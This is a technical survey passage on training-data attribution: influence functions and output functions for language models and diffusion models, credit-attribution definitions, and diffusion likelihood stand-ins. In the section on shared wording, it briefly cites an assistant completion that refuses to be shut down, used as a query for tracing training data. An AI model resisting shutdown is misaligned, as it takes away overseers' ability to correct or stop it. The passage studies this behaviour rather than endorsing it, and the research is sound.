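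The computation now requires far fewer resources. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. Its speed tests scored 512 training sequences per run, so searching a whole pretraining corpus is still a far larger job.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on accuracy in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, using the loss on held-out text as f. They left one example out of the training step that used it, repeated the remaining steps, and compared the real change in loss with the estimate. For GPT-2, an older small language model, the rank correlation was between 0.73 and 0.84 when the estimate was based on the optimiser used in training, and between 0.37 and 0.48 when it was based on a simpler one. For a fine-tuned model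 with a billion parameters, the corresponding ranges were 0.28 to 0.67 and 0.16 to 0.33. The estimates were worst at high learning rates.

### Shared wording or shared meaning?

Grosse and colleagues found that when f is the probability of an exact string, the size of the model affects whether the most influential training texts simply contain the same words. One of their completions was an assistant's refusal to be shut down, which included the words "continue existing". In the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the query but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few tokens with the query but had a related theme. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's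 computer asks why its crew has to leave.

Even in these models, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. With the order reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. This fits the choice of f, which measures how well the model predicts the completion from the prompt, not the prompt from the completion.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured this overlap. They gave 100 prompts to six small language models and, for each prompt, ranked 100,000 training documents twice. The first ranking used the size of each document's influence on the loss over the prompt and the model's own response. The second used BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.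 For a model with a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common, while unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%. Agreement ranged from none to nearly complete, depending on the prompt. When they left out the Hessian and compared gradients directly, the overlap fell to 1%. Shared wording therefore accounts for only part of the influence ranking in small models.

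Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance by training small models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern or mention both halves of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". Their f was the loss on the test sentence, and they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct version and on an incorrect one. For items that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. Up to 86% of the top ten showed the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself".

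Facts did worse, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both halves of the fact in one corpus, and 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the others mentioned only one half, such as "Paris" without "France". This may partly reflect how the models learn. Removing the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, along with many that mention only one, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-covered facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Most of the correct answers must therefore have had other support in the data.

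### When the wording changes but the answer doesn't

The probability of one string can mislead even when it is estimated perfectly. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "It is Paris" with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. This time it answers "Paris". The table shows two hypothetical deletions. Document A is a set of terse quiz answers, and document B is a geography text.

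| | Full data | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p("Paris") | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| p("It is Paris") | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| p(wrong answer) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| p(either correct wording) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Change in log p("Paris") | – | −0.69 | 0 |
| Change in log p(either correct wording) | – | 0 | −0.25 |

A is highly influential and B has no influence when f is the string's log-probability, and the reverse is true when f is the probability of the answer. Both results are correct, but someone who wants to know where the model learned the capital of France needs the second one.

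The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all completions with the same meaning. If G is that group of completions, then

∇ log p(G) = Σ [p(y)/p(G)] ∇ log p(y),

where the sum runs over the completions in G. This is an average of the gradients of the individual strings, weighted by how often the model uses each one. In the example, "Paris" gets a weight of 2/3 and "It is Paris" gets 1/3. An engineer can estimate the average by sampling many completions, keeping those that give the same answer, and averaging their gradients. No new attribution method is necessary, but a person or another model has to decide which completions mean the same thing. That is manageable for a capital city and much harder for a page of advice, where hardly any two samples will make all the same claims.

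### The effect of length

Longer completions have more terms in the sum, so small changes per token add up. If deleting a document lowers the probability of every token in a 200-token completion by 1%, f falls by 2.01 and the completion becomes about 7.5 times less probable. Halving the probability of a one-token answer lowers f by only 0.69. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare across completions of different lengths. Dividing by the number of tokens makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't change the ranking of training examples for a single completion, because every score is divided by the same number.

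So averaging can't isolate a short answer inside a long response, but scoring only the answer token can, as Li and colleagues did with science questions. This also removes some effects of phrasing, because the earlier tokens stay fixed. If f covers only "Paris" in "It is Paris", how often the model begins with "It is" doesn't affect the score.

The length of a training text can also distort its ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all gradients to the same norm so that a few texts with huge gradients would not dominate the ranking. This favours very short texts, in which a single name makes up much of the gradient. For the Wikipedia model, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

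### Contrasting answers and scoring behaviours

Another way to isolate the answer is to compare it with an alternative:

f(θ) = log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x).

Anything that affects both completions equally cancels out. If deleting the terse quiz answers halves the probability of "Paris" and also halves that of "Lyon", the contrast between the two doesn't change. The influence on the contrast is the difference between the two separate influences, because the influence-function formula is linear in ∇f. (This is only approximately true of the scores from Sindlinger and colleagues, who rescaled the gradients of the two sentences separately.)

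They also tried ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, without a contrast. This gave much the same results for facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns, but the contrast was essential for reflexives and for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation. However, an ordinary user may have no natural alternative to compare with. The choice of alternative matters because the training data that favour "Paris" over "Lyon" may differ from the data that favour "Paris" over "London".

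A contrast can also help with behaviour that has no single correct wording. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, discuss an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had picked out shared function words and isolated odd tokens as well as toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text, looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens instead of whole documents, and penalised those clusters during training. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Because they made several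 changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the contrast with non-toxic text.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) define f using a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a behaviour, rather than a target text. They point out that using single test examples can favour training texts with similar syntax over ones with similar meaning. They find the direction with a simple classifier trained on the activations or with a method that splits activations into separate features. On tests of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, this performed about as well as standard influence functions. Simpler approximations of it were more than ten times faster. The result depends on whether the chosen direction really represents the behaviour.

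### Counterfactual credit attribution

All of these methods produce a score, and someone still has to decide how high it must be for a training example to deserve credit. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the rule that a creator who doesn't acknowledge an earlier work should have been able to produce their own work without knowing of it. The paper turns this rule into a condition on any algorithm that returns an output with a list of credited inputs.

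Take a dataset S and a work s in it. Let P be the distribution of the algorithm's results on S in the cases where it doesn't credit s, and let Q be the distribution when s is missing from the dataset. The algorithm is an (ε, δ)-counterfactual credit attributor if, for every S and s and every set of possible results E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ.

Works that the algorithm always credits are exempt from the condition. Smaller values of the tolerances ε and δ make it stricter. An algorithm that credits everything satisfies the condition trivially. One that never credits anything must satisfy differential privacy, a standard guarantee that no single record changes the output much.

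Some classifiers meet the condition easily. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and only the points at the edge of the gap determine the boundary. Crediting those points satisfies the condition with ε = δ = 0, because removing any other point does not move the boundary. Livni and colleagues prove more generally that any learnable class of binary classifiers has a learning method that meets this strictest version of the condition and credits a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set.

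When δ is zero, the condition requires that the log-probability of each possible output differ by no more than ε between P and Q. It therefore has the same problem with paraphrases. If document A changes only how often a model outputs "Paris" instead of "It is Paris", as in the table, the model must credit A at least sometimes unless ε is 0.69 or more.

In the ICML paper *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) study credit to a database that a language model consults at deployment, such as a collection of documents it searches before answering. Their results don't cover credit to the training data. Removing a document from the database requires no retraining, so the counterfactual is much simpler to produce. They chose this setting partly because applying their counterfactual condition to training would give one fixed credit list for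 the whole model, but people want a list for each generated text. They expect crediting training data for individual outputs to be harder.

Cohen and Zhang show that a text of only two tokens can fail the condition even if each next-token prediction satisfies it and the credits for all the tokens are combined. Suppose the database holds one document, and the model's first token is "a" with probability 0.01 and "b" with probability 0.99, whether or not the document is included.

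- After "a", the model with the document writes "a" half the time and credits the document, and otherwise writes "b" without credit. Without the document, it always writes "b".
- After "b", it always writes "a". If the document is there, it always credits it.

Each step satisfies the condition with ε = δ = 0. But with the document present, "ab" is the only uncredited text, so it has probability 1 among uncredited texts. Without the document, its probability is 0.01, and making that probability smaller makes the gap as large as one likes. The credit decision at the second token depends on the first token, so looking only at uncredited texts changes the distribution of the first token too. Differential privacy doesn't have this problem. Its guarantees carry over from single tokens to whole texts, although they weaken with length.

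The other plan is to add credit to an existing model with a wrapper that leaves the distribution of texts unchanged and credits documents no more often than necessary. Cohen and Zhang prove that, with δ = 0 and only query access to the model, the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the output. In their worst case, the model writes ℓ random bits and then one more bit, which the document affects only if the earlier bits match a secret string. Finding the string takes on the order of 2^ℓ queries, but a correct wrapper would quickly reveal it, so the wrapper itself must make exponentially many queries.

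The same example led Cohen and Zhang to question the definition. Starting from an empty prompt, the document changes the distribution of outputs by at most 2^−ℓ, too little to detect when the texts are long. Yet even the best possible wrapper must credit the document with a fixed probability that doesn't shrink as ℓ grows. This happens because, with δ = 0, the condition applies to every output, however rare, and the document makes one very rare output too unlikely. The wrapper can't change the texts, so it has to credit the document for a fixed share of the other outputs to make the rare one a large enough share of those left uncredited. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether a positive δ, or letting the wrapper alter the text distribution slightly, would avoid this.

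## The probability of a generated image

One may ask whether a generated image would have been less likely without certain training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of copyright, where the question is whether removing certain works would substantially reduce the image's probability. The output function for this question is f(θ) = log p_θ(x), as for text, but a diffusion model doesn't give this value directly.

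### Why the probability is hard to compute

A diffusion model reaches an image through a long sequence of noisy arrays. Write x₀ for the finished image and x_T, …, x₁ for the arrays that led to it. Each step draws x_{t−1} from a bell curve whose centre depends on the network's noise prediction, so the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

p_θ(x₀, …, x_T) = p(x_T) · Π p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t).

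Many different sequences can end in the same image, and the image's probability adds up all of them:

p_θ(x₀) = ∫ p_θ(x₀, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T.

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 1,000 noise levels, this integral has about three million dimensions. Generating an image takes only one sequence, so a diffusion model can sample very well without anyone computing a probability.

Song and colleagues showed in 2021 how to calculate an image's probability density exactly, by replacing the random steps with a deterministic flow in which each starting array leads to a single image. The density at the image then follows from the density at the starting array and how much the flow stretches or squeezes space. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that this only makes sense if the training data have a continuous density. Pixel values are whole numbers, so researchers first have to add a little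 random noise to spread them across the gaps. The result is also the density under deterministic sampling, while the standard sampler adds fresh noise at each step and generally has a different distribution. Finally, an influence function needs the gradient of f, which here means differentiating through the whole flow.

Even an exact probability would have a version of the paraphrase problem. An image shifted one pixel to the left looks the same to a viewer, but it is a different image with its own probability.

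### Three stand-ins

Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three quantities that are easier to compute. The simplest is the denoising loss on the generated image, which is an average over noise levels:

ℓ(x₀, θ) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(x₀, θ), where ℓ_t(x₀, θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(a_t x₀ + b_t ε, t)‖².

Estimating the loss requires only the image and the model, and each random draw of a noise level and a noise sample takes one pass through the network. But the loss is not on the scale of a log-probability, so nobody can work out from a rise of 0.01 in the loss how many times less likely the image is.

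Another option is the probability of the sampling path, meaning the exact sequence of arrays that produced the image. Its logarithm is

log p_θ(x₀, …, x_T) = constant − Σ ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²),

where μ_θ is the centre of the bell curve at each step and σ_t² is its variance. This is an exact probability and involves no averaging, but it requires a record of every intermediate array, which nobody has for an image found online. It also ignores all the other paths to the same image. Suppose only two paths lead to an image, each with probability 0.1, and the software happened to take path A. After a deletion, path A has probability 0.02 and path B has 0.18. The path has become five times less likely, but the image is exactly as likely as before. Averaged over everything the full model generates, the log-probability of the path falls at least as much as that of the image, so this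 stand-in tends to overstate the effect.

The ELBO, the third stand-in, takes many paths into account. The software adds noise to the finished image, as in training, and checks how probable the model finds the resulting sequences. If q is the distribution of these noisy versions,

ELBO(x₀) = E_q[log p_θ(x₀, …, x_T) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀)] ≤ log p_θ(x₀).

The ELBO keeps the units of a log-probability but is lower than the true value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model's own distribution over the paths that end in x₀. Deleting data can change this gap as well as the probability. Suppose a deletion raises log p from −100 to −99 while the gap grows from 2 to 5. The ELBO then falls from −102 to −104, so the deleted data appear to have made the image more likely when they had made it less likely.

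Murata and colleagues note that models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed code of the image, so their ELBO bounds the probability of the code, not the pixels. They also note that a text-to-image model's ELBO bounds the probability of the image given the prompt.

### The same terms with different weights

The ELBO and the denoising loss are more alike than their formulas suggest. The centre of each bell curve is a linear function of the predicted noise, so an error in the noise prediction leads to a proportional error in the centre. Leaving aside a term for rounding to whole pixel values,

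ELBO(x₀) = constant − Σ w_t ℓ_t(x₀, θ), where w_t = (1 − λ_t²)² / (2σ_t² λ_t² b_t²).

Here λ_t = a_t/a_{t−1} is the fraction of the signal that survives the step from level t−1 to level t. The loss weights the same terms ℓ_t equally, while the ELBO gives far more weight to nearly clean images. With a standard schedule of 1,000 levels, w_t at level 10 is about eight times its value at level 100 and about sixteen times its value at level 500.

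The average loss and the ELBO can therefore suggest opposite effects of a deletion. If removing some data raises the term at level 10 by 1 and lowers the term at level 500 by 4, the average loss falls, which suggests a better fit, but the ELBO also falls, which suggests a worse one.

### How well influence functions predict the changes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested influence functions for these quantities on three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-2 is a subset of 5,000 photographs of cars and horses. ArtBench contains 50,000 artworks of 256 by 256 pixels in ten styles. They used the Gauss-Newton matrix for the Hessian and approximated it with a refined version of K-FAC. Earlier adaptations of TRAK to diffusion models used a cruder matrix, built by multiplying each training example's loss gradient by itself.

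They measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). For each CIFAR dataset, they drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half, and averaged the score over 200 generated images. For ArtBench, they drew 50 halves. The table shows the LDS for the K-FAC method with the gradient of the loss and with the gradient of the ELBO. The last column shows how well one extra model retrained on each half predicts the average of the five.

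| Quantity measured after retraining | Dataset | Loss gradient | ELBO gradient | One retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | CIFAR-2 | 0.27 | – | 0.50 |
| Denoising loss | CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | – | 0.41 |
| Denoising loss | ArtBench | 0.17 | – | 0.21 |
| ELBO | CIFAR-2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ELBO | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Exact log-probability | CIFAR-2 with added noise | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

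These scores are low partly because training is random. Even a model actually trained on the correct half of ArtBench scores only 0.21. A method that predicted the average over many runs could score higher than a single run, but the 0.21 shows that the effect of the data is small compared with the noise between runs.

TRAK scored between 0.09 and 0.10 for the loss on all three datasets, even after the researchers tuned its damping constant. With the default damping, its score on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.10 to 0.01, while the K-FAC score hardly changed. This sensitivity matters because tuning the constant requires retraining hundreds of models, and anyone who can retrain that many has less need for an estimate.

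In a second test, the researchers picked five generated images. For each one, they deleted the 2% or 10% of training images that each method ranked most influential, retrained the model from scratch, and recorded how much the loss on the generated image rose.

| Training images removed | CIFAR-2, 2% | CIFAR-2, 10% | CIFAR-10, 2% | CIFAR-10, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0019 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
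| Top influences by TRAK | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| Top influences by K-FAC | 0.0030 | 0.0044 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |

On CIFAR-2, removing the 10% of training images that K-FAC ranked highest raised the loss twice as much as removing a random 10%. But with only five generated images, the standard errors are between 0.0003 and 0.0006, so the differences when 2% is removed could be due to chance. D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK that replaces the loss with a different function, did about as well as K-FAC within these errors.

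### The wrong gradient can predict better

On both datasets, the gradient of the loss predicted changes in the ELBO better than the gradient of the ELBO did. This is the strangest result in the LDS table, because the estimate should use the gradient of the quantity it predicts. The same happened with the exact log-probability.

To find out why, Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked at the individual terms ℓ_t on CIFAR-2. They used the gradient of the loss at one noise level to predict the change in the loss at another. The last column below again comes from real retraining, and shows how well a retrained model's loss at a given noise level predicts the average change at that level.

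| Level of the loss to predict | Gradient from the same level | Gradient from level 200 | Gradient from level 500 | Retrained model, same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Gradients from noisier levels often predict changes at cleaner levels better than the correct gradient does. Gradients from cleaner levels don't predict changes at noisier levels well. For example, the gradient from level 100 scores only 0.04 for the loss at level 500. More noise doesn't always help, since gradients from levels 800 and 999 score about 0.03 for the loss at level 100. The useful range is roughly 200 to 500. This probably explains the ELBO result. The ELBO gives most weight to the cleanest levels, where the estimates are worst, while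 the loss gives more weight to the middle levels, whose gradients are better predictors.

In each row of the LDS table, the retrained models fix the true values, which stay the same whichever gradient goes into the estimate. If the wrong gradient predicts them better, the estimate based on the right gradient must contain a large error, and the wrong one happens to offset part of it. The better predictions therefore don't make the loss a better definition of influence on an image's probability. Retraining results support this explanation. When the researchers used retrained models in place of influence functions, the loss at the correct level was the best predictor at every level they tested except 999, the noisiest.

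A further experiment shows how unreliable such a substitute can be. Influence functions are exact only for tiny changes in the weight of the data, so a smaller change should make them more accurate. The researchers therefore kept all of CIFAR-2 in training and halved the weight of a random half instead of deleting it. The estimates got worse, and the correct gradient for the loss at level 100 now scored −0.03. The gradient from level 500, which had scored 0.16 when they deleted the data, scored −0.35, so its predictions tended to be in the wrong direction. Someone who had chosen level 500 for its score on the deletion benchmark would not have expected this.

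### Predicted improvements that rarely happen

As described earlier, influence functions predict both rises and falls in the loss, but retraining mostly raises it. This mismatch comes from a comparison on 50 generated images after removing random halves of the data. The predictions were split about evenly between rises and falls, but the actual loss rose every time at levels 1, 50 and 100 on CIFAR-2.

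The even split follows from the formula. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their estimated influences on any f do too. If removing one half of the data has a predicted effect of +0.02, removing the other half must have a predicted effect of −0.02. But either deletion leaves the model with half as much data, and both usually increase its loss on denoising the image, which a first-order estimate can't predict.

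The predictions were also too large. On CIFAR-2, they ranged from about −0.05 to 0.075, while the actual changes were between 0 and about 0.012. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that in earlier work on classifiers, influence functions instead underestimated the effect of removing groups. LDS does not detect wrong signs or wrong sizes because it compares only the order of the values. A method with a respectable LDS can therefore still be wrong about whether the probability would have fallen substantially, which is the copyright question.

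### When half the data makes little difference

The last of the three observations is a problem with the definition itself, so it would remain even with a perfect estimator. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the log-probabilities that the two models gave to the same generated images. The rank correlation between the models was 0.82 when each was trained on 10 images, 0.98 with 500, and 1.00 to two decimal places with 5,000 or more. The ELBO and the loss showed the same pattern. Other researchers have found that models trained on separate data can generate nearly identical images from the same noise.

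Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that, with enough training data, the probability of a generated image is close to constant whichever half of the data they remove. The correlations alone don't quite establish this, because they are computed across images. They show that both models rank the images in the same order, but they would still be 1 if every image had become less likely by the same factor. The LDS results also support the conclusion, however. For the ELBO, one retrained model scored 0.44 on CIFAR-2 and only 0.16 on the ten times larger CIFAR-10, so the choice of half explained much less of the variation on the larger dataset.

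This limits how useful probability is for assigning credit. If removing 25,000 random photographs barely changes the probability of an image, removing one will change it even less, and an exact leave-one-out calculation will show almost no effect for any single photograph. However, a random half of CIFAR-10 contains many horses similar to those in the other half. Removing every horse, or every work by one painter, leaves no such substitutes, so these results don't rule out a large effect from a well-defined group.

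### Variational autoencoders

Kong and Chaudhuri had already used a likelihood bound for attribution in 2021, in a kind of generator where it raises fewer difficulties. Their generators, called variational autoencoders (VAEs), turn an image x into a distribution Q(·|x) over short codes and turn a code c back into an image. The training loss is

ℓ_β(x) = β · KL(Q(·|x) ‖ P) − E log p(x | c),

where P is a fixed bell curve over codes, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average is over codes drawn from Q(·|x). When β = 1, this loss is exactly the negative of the ELBO. A VAE therefore trains on the ELBO itself, and nobody has to choose between the training loss and a bound on the probability.

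Kong and Chaudhuri tried Koh and Liang's influence functions on VAEs and found them inaccurate, possibly because the Hessian calculation was unstable. They switched to a version of TracIn, which doesn't need the Hessian. The gradients involve an average over random codes, and they proved that averaging over a limited number of codes gives an estimate close to the true influence with high probability.

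As a basic check, they tested how often a training image was its own most influential example. This happened at least 99% of the time for handwritten digits, but only about 60% of the time for CIFAR-10. They attributed the lower rate to a poorly fitted model, since VAEs trained on one CIFAR class at a time passed in 99.8% of cases. This test is weaker than retraining, because a method can identify an exact copy without correctly estimating the influence of other examples.

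Their results for test images also show what raises an image's likelihood. Among the 0.1% of training digits that most supported a test digit, about 82% were the same digit. About 40% of the strongest opponents were also the same digit, and the opponents typically had a different thickness or style. For CIFAR-10, the strongest supporters tended to match the test image's colours, including the background, and many were unusually bright or high in contrast. Such images have a large effect on how well the model reconstructs pixels, but a viewer asking where a picture of an aeroplane came from may not care about the shade of the sky. The test images were all held-out images, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on images that a VAE generated.

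### Recent replacements for the log-probability

Diffusion models now control robots by generating movements instead of pictures. Engineers want to know which demonstrations made a robot's action likely, and they face the same obstacle. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) starts with the gradient of an action's log-probability and replaces it with the gradient of the denoising loss, on the grounds that the loss is proportional to the variational lower bound. The loss and the bound weight their terms differently, so this is true of each term but not of the sum. The work then replaces the loss with the average squared size of the predicted noise, which involves no target. *ATHENA* (2026) does something similar for flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns to move noise towards data along straight lines. It uses a "square-flow" quantity for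 the robot's action and keeps the ordinary training loss for the demonstrations.

These substitutions may work well for choosing training data, but they are further from the original question about probability. How well they work may also depend on the estimator. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the gradient of the squared predicted noise in their K-FAC method, the resulting scores' correlation with the actual changes in loss at ten noise levels ranged from −0.13 to 0.03.

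*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines influence through changes in the model's score instead of a proxy for probability. The score is the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy image rises fastest, and a diffusion network gives it directly, as the predicted noise multiplied by a known negative factor. The method estimates influence from gradient similarities, then trains a compact representation to reproduce them so that later queries need no gradients. This avoids the three-million-dimensional integral, but a change in the score shows only that the model would denoise the image differently, not whether the image became more or less likely.

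## The denoising loss on a generated image

Most attribution methods for diffusion models use the denoising loss on the generated image as the output function f. The previous section treated this loss as a stand-in for the image's probability. Many researchers also use it in its own right, because it is the model's training objective and ordinary training software already computes it and its gradient.

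### How to compute it

The procedure is the same as in training. Mix the generated image x₀ with random noise ε at some level t to get x_t = a_t x₀ + b_t ε, have the network predict the noise, and take the squared error of its prediction. The average over many levels and noise arrays is f(x₀, θ). Repeating these steps with a retrained model θ′ and the same noise gives f(x₀, θ′), and the difference between the two is the influence of the deleted data. To measure the loss accurately, Lin and colleagues used 1,000 levels with three noise arrays at each, or 3,000 predictions per image for every model. (Georgiev and colleagues use the loss at a single step instead.)

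The correct answer is the noise just added, so nobody has to supply a label, but this assumes that x₀ is the picture under the noise. A very noisy array could have come from many different pictures, and the loss penalizes any prediction that points to a picture other than x₀. This makes sense in training, where x₀ is a real photograph that the developers want the model to learn. When x₀ is a generated image, the loss is still computed as if it were real data, even though nobody has decided that the model should produce that image.

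### Two models with the same loss

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values from −1 for black to 1 for white. The generated image is (0.2, −0.2), the noise is (0.5, 0.5), and the mixing coefficients are a_t = 0.6 and b_t = 0.8, so the noisy image is (0.52, 0.28). The original model predicts the noise as (1, 0) and the retrained model predicts it as (0, 1). Their losses are

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.5 and (0.5 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.5.

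The loss doesn't change, so by this measure the deleted data had no influence. But when we subtract each model's predicted noise from the noisy image, the original model's picture is (−0.47, 0.47), dark on the left and light on the right, and the retrained model's is the reverse, (0.87, −0.87).

This is the main objection Lin and colleagues raise. The loss measures how far each model's prediction is from the true noise, and two predictions can be equally far from it in different directions. The retrained model fits the image no worse than the original did, so zero is the right answer if the question is about fit, but it is wrong if the question is whether the deletion changed what the model does with this image.

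Lin and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained a diffusion model on the 5,000 photographs of CIFAR-2 and generated 60 images. For each image, they retrained the model without 1,000 random training images and generated again from the same noise. The pixel distance between the old and new images correlated at 0.26 with the difference in loss and at 0.49 with the difference between the two models' noise predictions. The two pairs with the smallest loss difference, 0.0007, were among the five pairs whose images had changed most. The difference in noise predictions correlates better partly because the software makes the image from those predictions, but it still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in pixel distance.

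They also imagine a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. When the model is trained without the cats, the same noise produces a dog. The first model's loss on the cat might equal the second model's loss on the dog. This example is less convincing because it compares losses on two different images. If f is the loss on the original cat image, it will probably be higher for a model that has never seen a cat.

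### Checking the argument about distributions

Lin and colleagues also make their case in terms of whole distributions. Let q be the distribution of the real data, p the original model's output distribution, and p′ the retrained model's. They treat the loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's distribution and q, and write the change in loss as

KL(p‖q) − KL(p′‖q) = KL(p‖p′) − ∫(p − p′) log q.

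The same equation appears in the conference version by Lin and colleagues, but it lacks a term. Since KL(p‖q) = ∫p log p − ∫p log q, expanding both sides gives

KL(p‖q) − KL(p′‖q) = KL(p‖p′) + ∫(p − p′) log p′ − ∫(p − p′) log q.

A case with only two possible images confirms the correction. Suppose each image makes up half of the real data, the original model generates them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the retrained model with 0.2 and 0.8. Both models have a divergence of 0.19 from the data, so the left side is 0. KL(p‖p′) is 0.83, and the term with log q is zero because q is the same for both images. The printed equation therefore reduces to 0 = 0.83. Adding the missing term, −0.83, makes both sides 0.

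The objection still holds, because the example shows two very different models with the same divergence from the data. But the correction changes the diagnosis. In the printed equation, the change in loss differs from KL(p‖p′) only by the term with log q, so a method that removed q would solve the problem. In the correct equation, the two still differ by another term when the term with log q is zero.

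### The accidental success of D-TRAK

The objection came after a puzzling experimental result. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, adapted TRAK to diffusion models by using the denoising loss as f. If φ(x) is the compressed gradient of f on an image x, and Φ stacks these gradients for all the training images, the score of training image x_j for a generated image z is

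φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x_j).

They then found, by luck, that the scores improved when φ was the gradient of some other function. The best substitute was ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², the squared size of the predicted noise, which leaves out the true noise. The table shows the linear datamodelling score (LDS) for generated images on CIFAR-2, with gradients averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 noise levels. In every row, the target was the actual change in the denoising loss after retraining.

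| Function that supplies the gradient | 10 levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ELBO | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Squared size of the predicted noise | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average of the predicted noise | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Largest entry of the predicted noise | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

These substitutes have no theoretical justification. The average of the predicted noise, for instance, should be near zero for almost any image. Zheng and colleagues named the method D-TRAK and said they could not explain why it worked. With the squared size, it beat TRAK on all five of their datasets, and it did better with 10 noise levels than TRAK did with 100. Part of the gap came from using the fully trained model, since TRAK did better with parameters from an earlier point in training. On one dataset of artworks, TRAK with 1,000 noise levels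 matched D-TRAK when it used the best such point. But finding that point, like tuning the damping constant, requires a benchmark of retrained models.

They looked for a cause by comparing the gradients:

∇‖ε_θ − ε‖² = 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ ∇ε_θ and ∇‖ε_θ‖² = 2 ε_θᵀ ∇ε_θ.

The gradients of the loss and of the prediction's squared size both contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the prediction responds to each parameter. The loss gradient weights ∇ε_θ by the prediction error, while the squared-size gradient weights it by the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the squared size preserves more of the information in ∇ε_θ. They also tried a range of weights, η ε_θ − (1 − η) ε, where η = 0.5 corresponds to the true loss and η = 1 to the squared size. The LDS was lowest for the true loss and rose as η moved away from 0.5 in either direction.

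### Two explanations

According to Lin and colleagues, the squared size works because it removes the influence of the reference. There are three reasons to doubt this. First, the squared size also has a reference, since ‖ε_θ‖² is the squared distance from an array of zeros. Second, it is 1 for both models in the two-pixel example, so it misses the change just as the loss does. Third, the version with η = 0 also beat the true loss, even though its weights consist only of the true noise. That version should have done badly if the reference were the problem.

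Mlodozeniec and colleagues point to the curvature estimate instead. TRAK and D-TRAK replace the Hessian with the matrix ΦᵀΦ, which is built from the same gradients as the rest of the formula, so changing the loss also changes the curvature estimate. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which they prefer, depends only on ∇ε_θ and not on the true noise, so changing the target doesn't affect it.

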